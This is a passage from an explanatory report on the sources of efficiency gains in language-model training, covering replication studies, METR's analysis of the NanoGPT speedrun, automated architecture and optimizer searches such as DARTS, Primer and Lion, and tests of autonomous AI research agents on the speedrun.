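The Chinchilla rule corrected an error in the earlier Kaplan rule. The OpenAI group behind the Kaplan rule had used the same learning rate schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, before the learning rate had come down, which made training on less data look worse than it was. In the meantime, developers trained GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, all very large models, on only about 300 billion tokens each. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues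 at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and matched the schedule to the length of each run. They predicted that Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters, should have been four times smaller and trained on about four times as much text. They then built that model with the same compute, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

DeepSeek's latent attention began with one researcher's idea. When a Transformer writes text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and for long texts these fill up the memory, so latent attention compresses them. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that a young researcher thought of an alternative after reviewing the main trends in attention design. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting the idea to work. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the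 model needs 70 kilobytes of this memory per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

The Muon optimizer came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classes it as original research. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compares Muon and other new optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW.

| Change | Year | Where people developed it | How they found it | Measured gain |
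|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture of experts | 2017 | Google and Jagiellonian University | Made a 1991 idea practical | Beat the best published language model with 6% of the operations per word and about an eighth of the chip time |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | Removed sequential processing | 6-fold less compute in English–German translation |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | Google | Tried new functions in a 2017 design | 1.17-fold in the MIT ablation |
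| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology | Derived it from a mathematical requirement | About 30% faster learning than with learned positions in EleutherAI's test; 1.44-fold over sinusoidal encoding in the MIT ablation |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | DeepMind | Rechecked an earlier rule with over 400 runs | 1.2- to 7-fold, growing with compute, in the MIT calculation |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford and the University at Buffalo | Applied known techniques to memory traffic | 15% faster training for BERT and 3-fold for GPT-2; no saving in operations |
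| Latent attention | 2024 | DeepSeek | One researcher's idea, then months of team work | 7-fold less memory per token than Llama 3.1 405B when running |
| Muon | 2024 | NanoGPT speedrun | Original research during a public contest | For the fastest optimizers of its type, 1.4-fold over AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion |

Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company, account for four of the eight rows, and Shazeer contributed to three of those. The ideas in the other four came from a university collaboration, two Chinese companies and a public contest, so important ideas have also come from outside the largest developers.

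The table lists some famous successes, and their gains can't be multiplied together because they measure different things. It leaves out anything that developers kept secret, which may be a lot. Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best labs abroad to get the same results, and he attributed a factor of two to model design and training and another factor of two to data. The table also omits better data, which tends to come from many people collecting and filtering text and has no obvious inventor.

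### Most published ideas don't transfer

A researcher with an idea for a better model normally tries it on a small model first and moves to larger ones if it works. Most ideas fail at some stage. Researchers rarely publish the failures, but they sometimes retest each other's successes.

The best-known retest of Transformer variants is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Narang, Chung and colleagues, mostly at Google, rebuilt more than 40 published variants in a single codebase. They trained each at about the size of a 223-million-parameter baseline, on about 34 billion tokens, with the same settings. They tested the models on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and trained separate models for translation.

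Most of the changes to the Transformer didn't help. The plain Transformer reached a loss of 1.838. SwiGLU lowered this to 1.789, mixture of experts to 1.785, and RMSNorm to 1.821, with RMSNorm also running slightly faster. Many of the more ambitious redesigns did worse than the original. The changes that worked were mostly ones that were minor, added parameters or running time, or were developed in the same codebase.

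To check whether they had made mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. The team also tried 25 new configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat their first attempt, and neither matched the plain Transformer. They concluded that many published gains probably depend on details of the original code and tasks.

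The fixed settings are the weak point, because a new component may need a different learning rate or, as in the MIT ablations, different parts around it. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change shouldn't need delicate tuning. That is a sensible standard for a developer choosing what to adopt, but some of the changes that failed may have been good ideas tested with the wrong settings.

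Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), they tested 19 changes on a 1.2-billion-parameter model (they count 20, but one is the unmodified baseline) and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference.

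With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 62% chance of at least one false success. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two improvements remained. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points, and HybridNorm, which mixes two ways of placing normalization, raised it by 0.7. Even two may be too many, because the test treats the random variation between runs as known, but Zhao and colleagues estimated it from three runs of the baseline.

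They then moved up to 3 billion parameters, where each run took about nine times as much chip time. HybridNorm's training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts, a known problem with its type of normalization in deep networks. Seven other configurations that had beaten the baseline at the smaller size did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They ran the baseline only once at 3 billion parameters, but those margins are several times the variation they had seen at 1.2 billion, so some of the gains that failed the stricter test are probably real but small. The ranking of the configurations changed a lot, however, and a combination that had been seventh at 1.2 billion parameters came first at 3 billion.

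Researchers can also keep a bad idea if they choose the wrong measure, such as loss alone. One variant, sigmoid attention, had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks.

Small tests can also wrongly rule out ideas that work only at scale. Hyper-connections, which add extra channels between layers, did badly in the Tencent study, although their inventors had reported gains in a much larger mixture-of-experts model. The version Zhao and colleagues tested was also simplified, so its poor results are weak evidence about the original.

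Wen and colleagues found similar problems in comparisons of optimizers. Papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but researchers had often tuned the new optimizer more carefully than AdamW. With fair tuning, the gains were smaller, and they shrank as models grew. Muon and similar optimizers were among the fastest at every model size, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

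### METR's classification of the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows successful research in more detail because each record comes with its code and usually an account of where the idea came from. In April 2026, a researcher at METR used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to help classify all 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. The contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Four records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person.

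The researcher rated each record on two scales, one for how hard the idea was to see and one for where it came from.

| Scale | Level | Meaning | Example from the speedrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow | Simple use of a library, or a changed setting | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch |
| Depth | Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three phases |
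| Depth | Deep | A new idea, or a non-obvious use of one from elsewhere | Adding signals to each layer based on pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon |
| Origin | Imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | FlashAttention 3 |
| Origin | Adapted | Existing work with major changes | Skip connections in the style of U-Net, an image model |
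| Origin | Invented | Began in the speedrun | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention |

Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speedup of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold overall. Because speedups multiply, the deep ideas and the breakthrough contributed only about 1.5-fold. When the ideas are grouped by origin, imported ideas contributed 6.7-fold, adapted ones 3.0-fold and invented ones 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the total speedup and invented ones for about a seventh.

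Invention became more common as the contest went on. Muon was the only invented idea in the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research. About a third of the later records introduced something new. In all, roughly 20 records introduced new ideas, and they sped up training by an average of only about 2% each.

Original research still matters, because every imported idea was original somewhere else. Record 12, for example, made training 30% faster by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for writing attention code. The contestant's part was fairly simple, but METR notes that the tool is sophisticated. The 6.7-fold figure therefore measures what contestants gained by applying other people's research. The depth scale can underrate recent ideas, because an idea counts as a breakthrough only once others have adopted it widely, which takes time. The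 ratings are also one researcher's judgement, and someone else might rate the ideas differently.

METR cautions that the records include only ideas that worked, so nobody can tell from them how many attempts or hours of work each success took. In July, METR (2026) gave a similar warning about reports of AI contributions to contests like this one. METR also cautions that pre-training is only one part of AI research, and faster progress there may not carry over to the rest.

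Some tricks that work on the contest's small model probably do nothing for a frontier model. METR suggests that the Muon optimizer could help larger models too, because its benefits grow with scale. Wen and colleagues found that these benefits shrank between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, although developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon.

### A few large discoveries or many small ones?

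In the speedrun, progress came mostly from many small steps. The average record made training less than 5% faster. In the MIT study, by contrast, two advances, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for about 88% of the gain since 2012 on a logarithmic scale.

The two results are compatible. The speedrun started in 2024 from a Transformer, so its code already included the largest discovery. It also used one small model, so ideas that help more at larger sizes got no extra credit. The MIT study's extrapolation to a large scale gives those ideas more weight.

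Engineers get more of the credit when progress is measured by training time instead of the number of operations. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a model to GPT-2's level has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware since 2019. Cutting the number of operations by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year would account for only about a 27- to 41-fold gain over seven years. Most of the remaining factor of roughly 20 would have to come from work such as FlashAttention and less precise number formats. Gundlach puts the total fall in cost much lower, at about 75-fold, so the engineering share is very uncertain. When progress is measured by benchmark scores, more of the credit goes to the many people who collect, filter and write training data.

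The answer also depends on what counts as one discovery. The Transformer used attention, residual connections, layer normalization and the Adam optimizer, all of which other researchers had already published. Vaswani and colleagues showed that a model could drop recurrence entirely. Other groups were already trying to reduce sequential computation, and the developers of ByteNet and ConvS2S had built translation models that used convolutions instead of recurrence. If the Google team had not found the Transformer, another group might well have found something similar, though perhaps years later. The MIT study's 352-fold gain over LSTMs would then greatly overstate the difference the team's eight researchers made.

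Researchers continued to make large discoveries after the period the MIT study covers. Reasoning training gave a roughly 10-fold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which is larger than any gain in the speedrun. It too builds on earlier work, since reinforcement learning is decades old and only became useful here once language models could already solve some of the practice problems.

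## What has automated architecture search contributed?

In automated architecture search, people define a set of possible models, and a program generates candidates from it, tests them and keeps the best. The same approach can find other parts of the training process, such as the optimizer. Google ran most of the best-known searches, between 2016 and 2023. Several of the results cut the compute needed by about half, and developers still use some of them, but none came close to the Transformer's efficiency gain.

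### The three parts of a search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a search into the space of possible designs, the method for choosing which ones to try, and the method for scoring them.

People define the search space, usually by fixing the outline of the network and letting the program design a small block, called a cell, that repeats throughout it. In NASNet, a popular space for image classifiers, each cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it and combines them in five steps. At each step, the program picks two earlier results and applies an operation to each, chosen from a fixed list of filters and averages that were already common in image models.

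Some search methods pick candidates at random. More elaborate ones use earlier results to choose what to try next.

Scoring candidate designs uses most of the compute, because the reliable way to judge a design is to train it fully. To reduce this, researchers train smaller versions, stop training early, or let many candidates share one set of trained weights. These shortcuts can rank designs wrongly. Li and Talwalkar ran one search method four times and trained the winner of each run. The design that ranked first after 100 passes through the data came last after 600.

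### Reinforcement learning, evolution and gradients

The modern wave of architecture searches began with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which trained one neural network to design others. This "controller", a small LSTM, picks the height and width of each layer's filters (each 1, 3, 5 or 7), then the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and which earlier layers to connect, one choice at a time. Even ignoring the choice of connections, a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵ possible designs, or about 10²⁷.

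A program then trains the design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measures its accuracy on photographs held back from training. This accuracy, cubed, is the reward R. The controller's parameters θ then move in the direction

(1/m) Σ_k Σ_t ∇_θ log P(a_t | earlier choices) · (R_k − b),

where a_t is the t-th choice in a design, m is the number of designs in the batch, and b is a running average of past rewards. If a design does better than average, the update makes each of its choices more likely. If it does worse, they become less likely.

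Zoph and Le trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, close to the 3.46% of the best hand-designed network they listed. They also found a replacement for the LSTM's cell that lowered the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank by 3.6, to 62.4. Better training methods later brought an LSTM's perplexity down to 57.3. A search over recurrent cells could not have found the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and uses no recurrence.

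*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to search the NASNet space. The program starts by training 100 random designs. It then repeatedly draws 25 designs at random, copies the most accurate and makes one small random change, such as swapping an operation. It trains the new design, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member. Removing the oldest instead of the worst keeps the search from settling too early on designs that look good at first. After 20,000 models, Real and colleagues enlarged the best design, AmoebaNet-A. Its first guess was correct for 83.9% of ImageNet images, a record at the time.

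Both methods train thousands of separate networks. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, avoided this by training one network that contains all the options at once. Wherever the program must choose an operation, DARTS uses a weighted mixture of all of them:

mixture(x) = Σ_o [exp(α_o) / Σ_o′ exp(α_o′)] · o(x).

Here o(x) is the result of operation o, and α_o is an adjustable number that sets its weight. With three operations and α values of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights vary smoothly, the program can adjust them by gradient descent, the method that also trains the network. The aim is to find

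the α that minimizes L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α).

L_train is the loss on the training data, L_val the loss on held-back data, and w the network's ordinary parameters. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the network after every change to α. DARTS instead approximates w*(α) with a single training step and alternates between updating α and w. At the end, it keeps only the operations with the largest weights, and the resulting design is then trained from scratch.

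| Search | Method | Cost in GPU-days (one GPU running for a day) | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | Reinforcement learning | About 11,000 to 22,000 | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A, 2018 | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B, 2018 | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS, 2018 | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 0.5 for one run | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2018 | Gradient descent | 4, plus 1 to pick the best of four runs | 2.76% |

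The first row gives a range because the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that the 800 GPUs ran for three to four weeks, while a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), reports two. The GPUs also differed between searches, and the later networks used newer training techniques, so only large differences are meaningful. Even so, search methods themselves became much more efficient, and the GPU time needed for a search fell more than a thousandfold in about two years.

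### EfficientNet and the 44-fold gain

EfficientNet-b0, the model that matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute in Hernandez and Brown's study, came from a search. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, reused a space from an earlier Google search for phone models. Its main building block came from MobileNetV2, which people had designed. The program looked for the network with the highest value of

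accuracy × (operations / 400 million)^(−0.07),

where "operations" means the number needed to classify one photograph. Doubling the operations lowers this score by about 5%, so a network twice as expensive has to be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to break even.

Tan and Le then wrote a rule for enlarging the network. Developers had usually made an image model bigger by adding layers, widening the layers or feeding in sharper pictures. The rule does all three together:

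depth = 1.2^φ, width = 1.1^φ, resolution = 1.15^φ.

Each step up in φ roughly doubles the operations, since they grow in proportion to depth, width squared and resolution squared. People chose the form of the rule, and a small automated search on the base network set the three constants. At about four times the operations, the rule gave higher accuracy than the best way of enlarging a single dimension, by 2 percentage points on EfficientNet-b0 and by 0.6 to 1.4 points on three hand-designed networks.

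The base network seems to matter more than the rule for enlarging it. When both were enlarged by the same rule, EfficientNet-b0 reached 81.1% accuracy with 1.8 billion operations per photograph, while the hand-designed ResNet-50 reached only 78.8% with 16.7 billion. Tan and Le acknowledge that better training settings also helped EfficientNet.

The 44-fold figure refers to the base network before any enlargement, so the scaling rule contributed nothing to it. The other models that held the efficiency record in Hernandez and Brown's study were all designed by hand:

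| Model | Designed by | Reduction in passes through the photographs | Reduction in operations per pass | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | People | 11-fold | 0.38-fold (an increase) | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | People | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | People | 3.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | People | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
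| EfficientNet-b0 | Search within a space set by people | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

The search therefore improved on the best hand-designed network by a factor of 1.8, which is about a sixth of the total gain since AlexNet on a logarithmic scale. Some of that improvement may come from training settings rather than the search. EfficientNet-b0 needs more operations per photograph than ShuffleNet v2 but fewer in total, because it reaches the target in 4 passes instead of 20. Tan supplied the EfficientNet result from his own training runs, whereas Hernandez and Brown trained ShuffleNet with standard settings.

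None of these figures include the compute used by the search. Hernandez and Brown list this as a limitation, and Tan and Le do not report how much their search used. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. By the formula in Hernandez and Brown's appendix, reaching AlexNet's level takes about 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP with EfficientNet-b0 and 10.8 × 10¹⁵ with ShuffleNet v2, a saving of 4.8 × 10¹⁵ per run. Suppose the search trained 1,000 candidates, each with as much compute as EfficientNet-b0 needs to reach that level. The search would use 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and developers would need about 1,250 training runs to save that much. If a developer ran the search and trained the model only once, the total would be about 23 times the compute used to train AlexNet.

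That test is harsh because researchers don't generally design new networks just to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 and needs about a tenth of the operations per image. Everyone who uses the published model benefits from that saving. The figures also leave out the experiments that went into hand-designed networks. The search cost matters most to whoever pays for it and very little to developers who download the finished model.

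### Searches for better language models

Google's first major search for a better Transformer produced the Evolved Transformer in 2019. The search started from the original Transformer, and the Evolved Transformer outperformed it on four translation benchmarks, according to *AutoTrans* (2020). *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of Google's search at up to $150,000, compared with about $1,250 for one run of its own gradient-based search. The cheaper search gave slightly better results in three of four comparisons.

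The Evolved Transformer's advantage mostly disappeared when *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) tested it on predicting text. It was 1.23 times as efficient as the original Transformer in a small test, but slightly less efficient in a larger one. The search that produced it had compared designs after the same number of training steps, which favoured a deeper network that learned more per step but took longer over each one.

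For Primer, So and colleagues gave every candidate the same amount of chip time instead. They also let the program work with much smaller parts, so it could assemble attention from basic operations such as adding, multiplying and taking exponentials. The search started from copies of the Transformer and tried about 25,000 variants. The program stopped the worse half of the candidates at each of four checkpoints and trained the survivors for only 7 hours, although the goal was the best result after 24. Together these shortcuts reduced the search's compute by a factor of about 21.

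The winning program multiplied some values by −1.12 for no benefit and shared some parameters in a way that generally hurt performance. When So and colleagues tested the changes separately in two codebases, they found two that reliably helped. One adds a small filter inside attention that mixes each token's values with those of the two tokens before it. The other, squared ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, as a standard ReLU does, but also squares positive ones.

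Squared ReLU, which the NanoGPT speedrun now uses, came out of this search. The search started from a Transformer program in which the ReLU, the step that takes a maximum, feeds straight into the next layer. The evolved program squares the ReLU's output first. Researchers had studied similar functions before, but So and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that such functions helped Transformers. People still had to pick squared ReLU out of a program of more than 50 instructions and show that it worked elsewhere.

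Primer's gain depends heavily on which model it is compared with. At 537 million parameters, it matched Google's original T5 Transformer with 4.2 times less compute. Against a Transformer with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, two improvements that people had already found, the gain was 2-fold. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched a model similar to a small GPT-3 with a third of the compute, but that model had neither improvement. David So and colleagues avoided a common source of exaggerated gains by using settings tuned for the Transformer and doing no extra tuning for Primer.

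They also report that Primer's savings grow with compute, but only the absolute number of operations saved grew. When each model had the best size for its budget, the lines of loss against compute were roughly parallel, so the compute-equivalent gain was about constant. The gain did rise when they kept a model's size fixed and trained it for longer, but they point out that anyone can inflate a gain this way by overtraining the baseline.

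Primer is unusual in that the compute used in its search was published, at about 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the 1.9-billion-parameter Transformer took 2.96 × 10²² FLOP, and Primer matched it with a third of that. This one run saved more than nine times the compute used in the search. Counting the whole search as part of that run would lower the gain from 3-fold to about 2.5-fold. However, So and colleagues established the result with two full-length training runs at this size, which took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, far more than the search took and more than Primer would save in one run at this size.

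Automated searches have also contributed to other common components. Swish, the activation function used in SwiGLU, became popular after an automated search at Google identified it, although other researchers had already proposed the same function under another name.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied evolutionary search to the optimizer. The search started from AdamW and changed it one line at a time, using 45 mathematical functions. It scored each version by training a small model for less than 20 minutes. The full search took about 3,000 days of chip time on the TPU v2, an older Google AI chip.

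The real training runs could be more than 10,000 times as large as these tests, so many of the evolved optimizers worked only on small models. In about half of 50 runs, results on a larger check began to get worse early in the search even as the small-scale score kept improving. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. The program they selected still contained an arcsine and other odd steps, and they simplified it into an optimizer called Lion:

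update = sign(0.9 m + 0.1 g)
new m = 0.99 m + 0.01 g

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and m is a running average of past gradients. The sign function keeps only the direction of each adjustment, so every parameter moves by the same amount, apart from a standard term that shrinks large parameters. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

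Chen and colleagues report that Lion cut pre-training compute by up to 5-fold for image classifiers and up to 2-fold for language models. On some large language datasets, though, the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues later found that the speedups claimed for new optimizers, of up to 2-fold, tend to shrink with fair tuning. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, praises Lion for being short and readable, but warns that optimizers found on small tasks need especially careful testing at other sizes.

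### Would random search have done as well?

If picking designs at random works nearly as well as a sophisticated search, the people who defined the search space deserve much of the credit. Li and Talwalkar tested random selection in the spaces that DARTS used. They trained one set of shared weights, using a different random design for each batch of data. They then used those weights to score thousands of random designs and retrained the best from scratch.

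| Method | Perplexity on the Penn Treebank | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |

Random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS on text and slightly worse on images, using a similar amount of computing. The text result was partly luck, since a second attempt did worse, at 56.5. Random search had looked much weaker in earlier papers because they tested so few random designs. One paper tested a single design, while Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping method tried more than 300 on text and more than 700 on images. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on search methods and found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of them from the published materials.

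The search spaces themselves were very good. In the DARTS paper, the best of 24 randomly chosen image networks had an error rate of 3.29%. The best hand-designed network in Zoph and Le's comparison had an error rate of 3.46% and about eight times as many parameters. Newer training tricks account for some of the random network's advantage. Hand-designed models remained competitive. An LSTM with a better output layer reached a perplexity of 54.4, lower than that of every searched design in Li and Talwalkar's table.

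However, Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each in the NASNet space, and random search did worst. Their random search trained every candidate for the full period, though, and Li and Talwalkar argue that stopping bad candidates early makes random search far more efficient.

Random search fails badly in larger search spaces. In tests by So and colleagues, 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Chen and colleagues tried more than 2 million random optimizers, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. Evolutionary search also beat tuning only AdamW's constants, even though the tuning had four times the compute.

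These results show that the search method matters when the space contains mostly bad designs. But people still deserve much of the credit, because both searches began with an excellent human design. So and colleagues report that searching their space was infeasible without a strong starting point. People supply knowledge through the list of options in a narrow space, and through the starting design, such as the Transformer or AdamW, in a wide one. The program contributes the improvement on that design, which was about 2-fold for Primer against a well-equipped Transformer, whereas in the MIT study the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain.

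*Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020), a survey of models for phones, concludes that architecture search can combine existing units but "can not invent new techniques". That is fair for a search space like NASNet, where every operation comes from a list, but too strong for Primer and Lion, whose search programs worked with basic mathematical operations and produced rules that people had not been using.

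### Searches for models that run faster

Much of the recent work aims to make trained models run more efficiently, usually on a particular kind of chip. The number of operations doesn't reliably predict speed, because some operations leave a chip idle until data arrives. MnasNet, the 2018 Google project whose search space EfficientNet reused, therefore timed its candidate models on real phones.

Liquid AI, a start-up founded by MIT researchers, used the same principle for language models. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search that measured speed and memory use on the target devices. The resulting models use full attention in only a few layers and rely mainly on short filters that mix neighbouring tokens, similar to the filter that Primer's search added to attention. Liquid AI reports that they process and generate text up to twice as fast as other models of similar size on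 ordinary processors.

In *Jet-Nemotron* (2025), Gu, Hu and colleagues at Nvidia reduced the computation needed for the search by starting from an already trained model. They froze the parts of the model that process each token separately and searched only over attention. They used a program to identify the layers that most needed full attention, and in the rest they substituted a kind they had designed to need less computation. They then searched for sizes of the new attention's parts that suited the chip. The 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat Qwen3 and other leading models of similar size on a range of benchmarks, and it generated text up to 53.6 times as fast.

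The largest speedups apply to very long texts, where full attention must read a lot of stored data for every new token. They are also not compute-equivalent gains in training. Jet-Nemotron depends on an existing model and, as with DistilBERT, its training compute does not include the compute used to train the original.

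## What do AI research agents find when they work alone?

A research agent is a language model that proposes changes to a program, edits the code, runs experiments and decides what to try next. In a classical architecture search, people list the options in advance, or at least the operations a program can use to build designs. An agent can rewrite any code its instructions allow it to change, and it draws on what it learned about published research during training. Some agents can also look up papers as they work.

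By late 2026, the best agents could match or beat human experts at improving a training method when experiments were short and had a clear score. Most of their gains came from tuning and combining known methods, and researchers have tested few of those gains in large models.

### One agent, a hundred experiments

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave an agent an unusual image classifier to improve. Its attention compares features with one another instead of regions of the picture, so the standard recipes for vision Transformers don't directly apply. In each round, the agent:

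1. reads its log of earlier experiments and, if it has access, searches the literature
2. proposes one change and writes down the reason for it
3. edits the code and checks that the model stays within its size and compute limits
4. submits a training run and stops until the run ends
5. records the result, then keeps the change if the model beats the best one so far and restores the old code if it doesn't.

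The project took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, and about 80% of that gain came from one early change, when the agent added a feedforward layer to each attention block. This layer is a standard part of a Transformer, but the weak starting model lacked it.

Progress then slowed. Of the last 29 changes in the first phase, six helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. Safdar and Saadeldin next gave the agent access to papers and told it that it could change the code as well as the settings. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, but the success rate rose only from 36% to 38%. The agent received the papers and the new instruction at the same time, so the effect of the papers alone is unclear.

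The rule in step 5 makes the agent discard any change that hurts at first, even if it would allow a larger gain later. Late in the project, the agent repeatedly wrote in its log that it should switch to a different kind of design, then proposed another small variation. This is one agent on one problem, but the same rule is common in other agent systems.

### Eighteen models on the speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, appears to be the largest public test of agents working alone. The company ran 18 models a total of 153 times on the track of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Each run used eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the longest lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access. Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier runs had lacked new ideas because they focused on other contestants' entries,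 and a few trials suggested that agents were slightly more creative when they couldn't search for papers.

The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps to reach a loss of 3.28. They knew a better recipe existed but not what was in it. The best human entry, which the contest had not yet accepted, needed 2,600 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe that was merely lucky would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

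Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 564 steps of the 690-step gap, or 81.7%.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, with Prime Intellect's own agent software | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
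| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The ranking is rough. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, which is more than Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5. Much of Fable 5's final lead came from running three times as long. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the accompanying results page, also marks several lower-ranked models as still running.

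Closing 81.7% of the gap also meant only a 1.21-fold improvement, from 3,290 to 2,726 steps, compared with 1.27-fold for the human record. The saving in compute may be smaller still, because an optimizer that takes fewer steps can need more arithmetic at each one.

Nearly all the models found the same successful ideas. They rescaled updates more effectively, limited the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged the weights near the end of training. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

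The stronger models differed from the weaker ones mostly in how they tested these ideas. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, or after a crash that their own code had caused. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful form of normalization because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and ran all eight only when the result looked promising. They also revisited old decisions. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of an earlier record after a new normalization made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs that each hurt alone but helped together. One late retest saved it 31 steps.

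Measuring noise was a large part of this. Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated how much the loss varies between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and those runs cluster near the top of the table. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on one seed can detect smaller improvements with the same compute.

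Some agents also saved chip time with small simulations. Kimi K3 simulated one step of the Muon optimizer and found constants that looked much cleaner mathematically. When it used them in a real training run, the loss got slightly worse, so it rejected them.

### From under 20% to 9.3% to 81.7%

Agents did poorly on an earlier test built from the same contest. For Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the task was to start from one human record and match the next. If t₁ is the training time of the first record, t₂ that of the next and t′ the agent's, the agent recovers

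(t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂)

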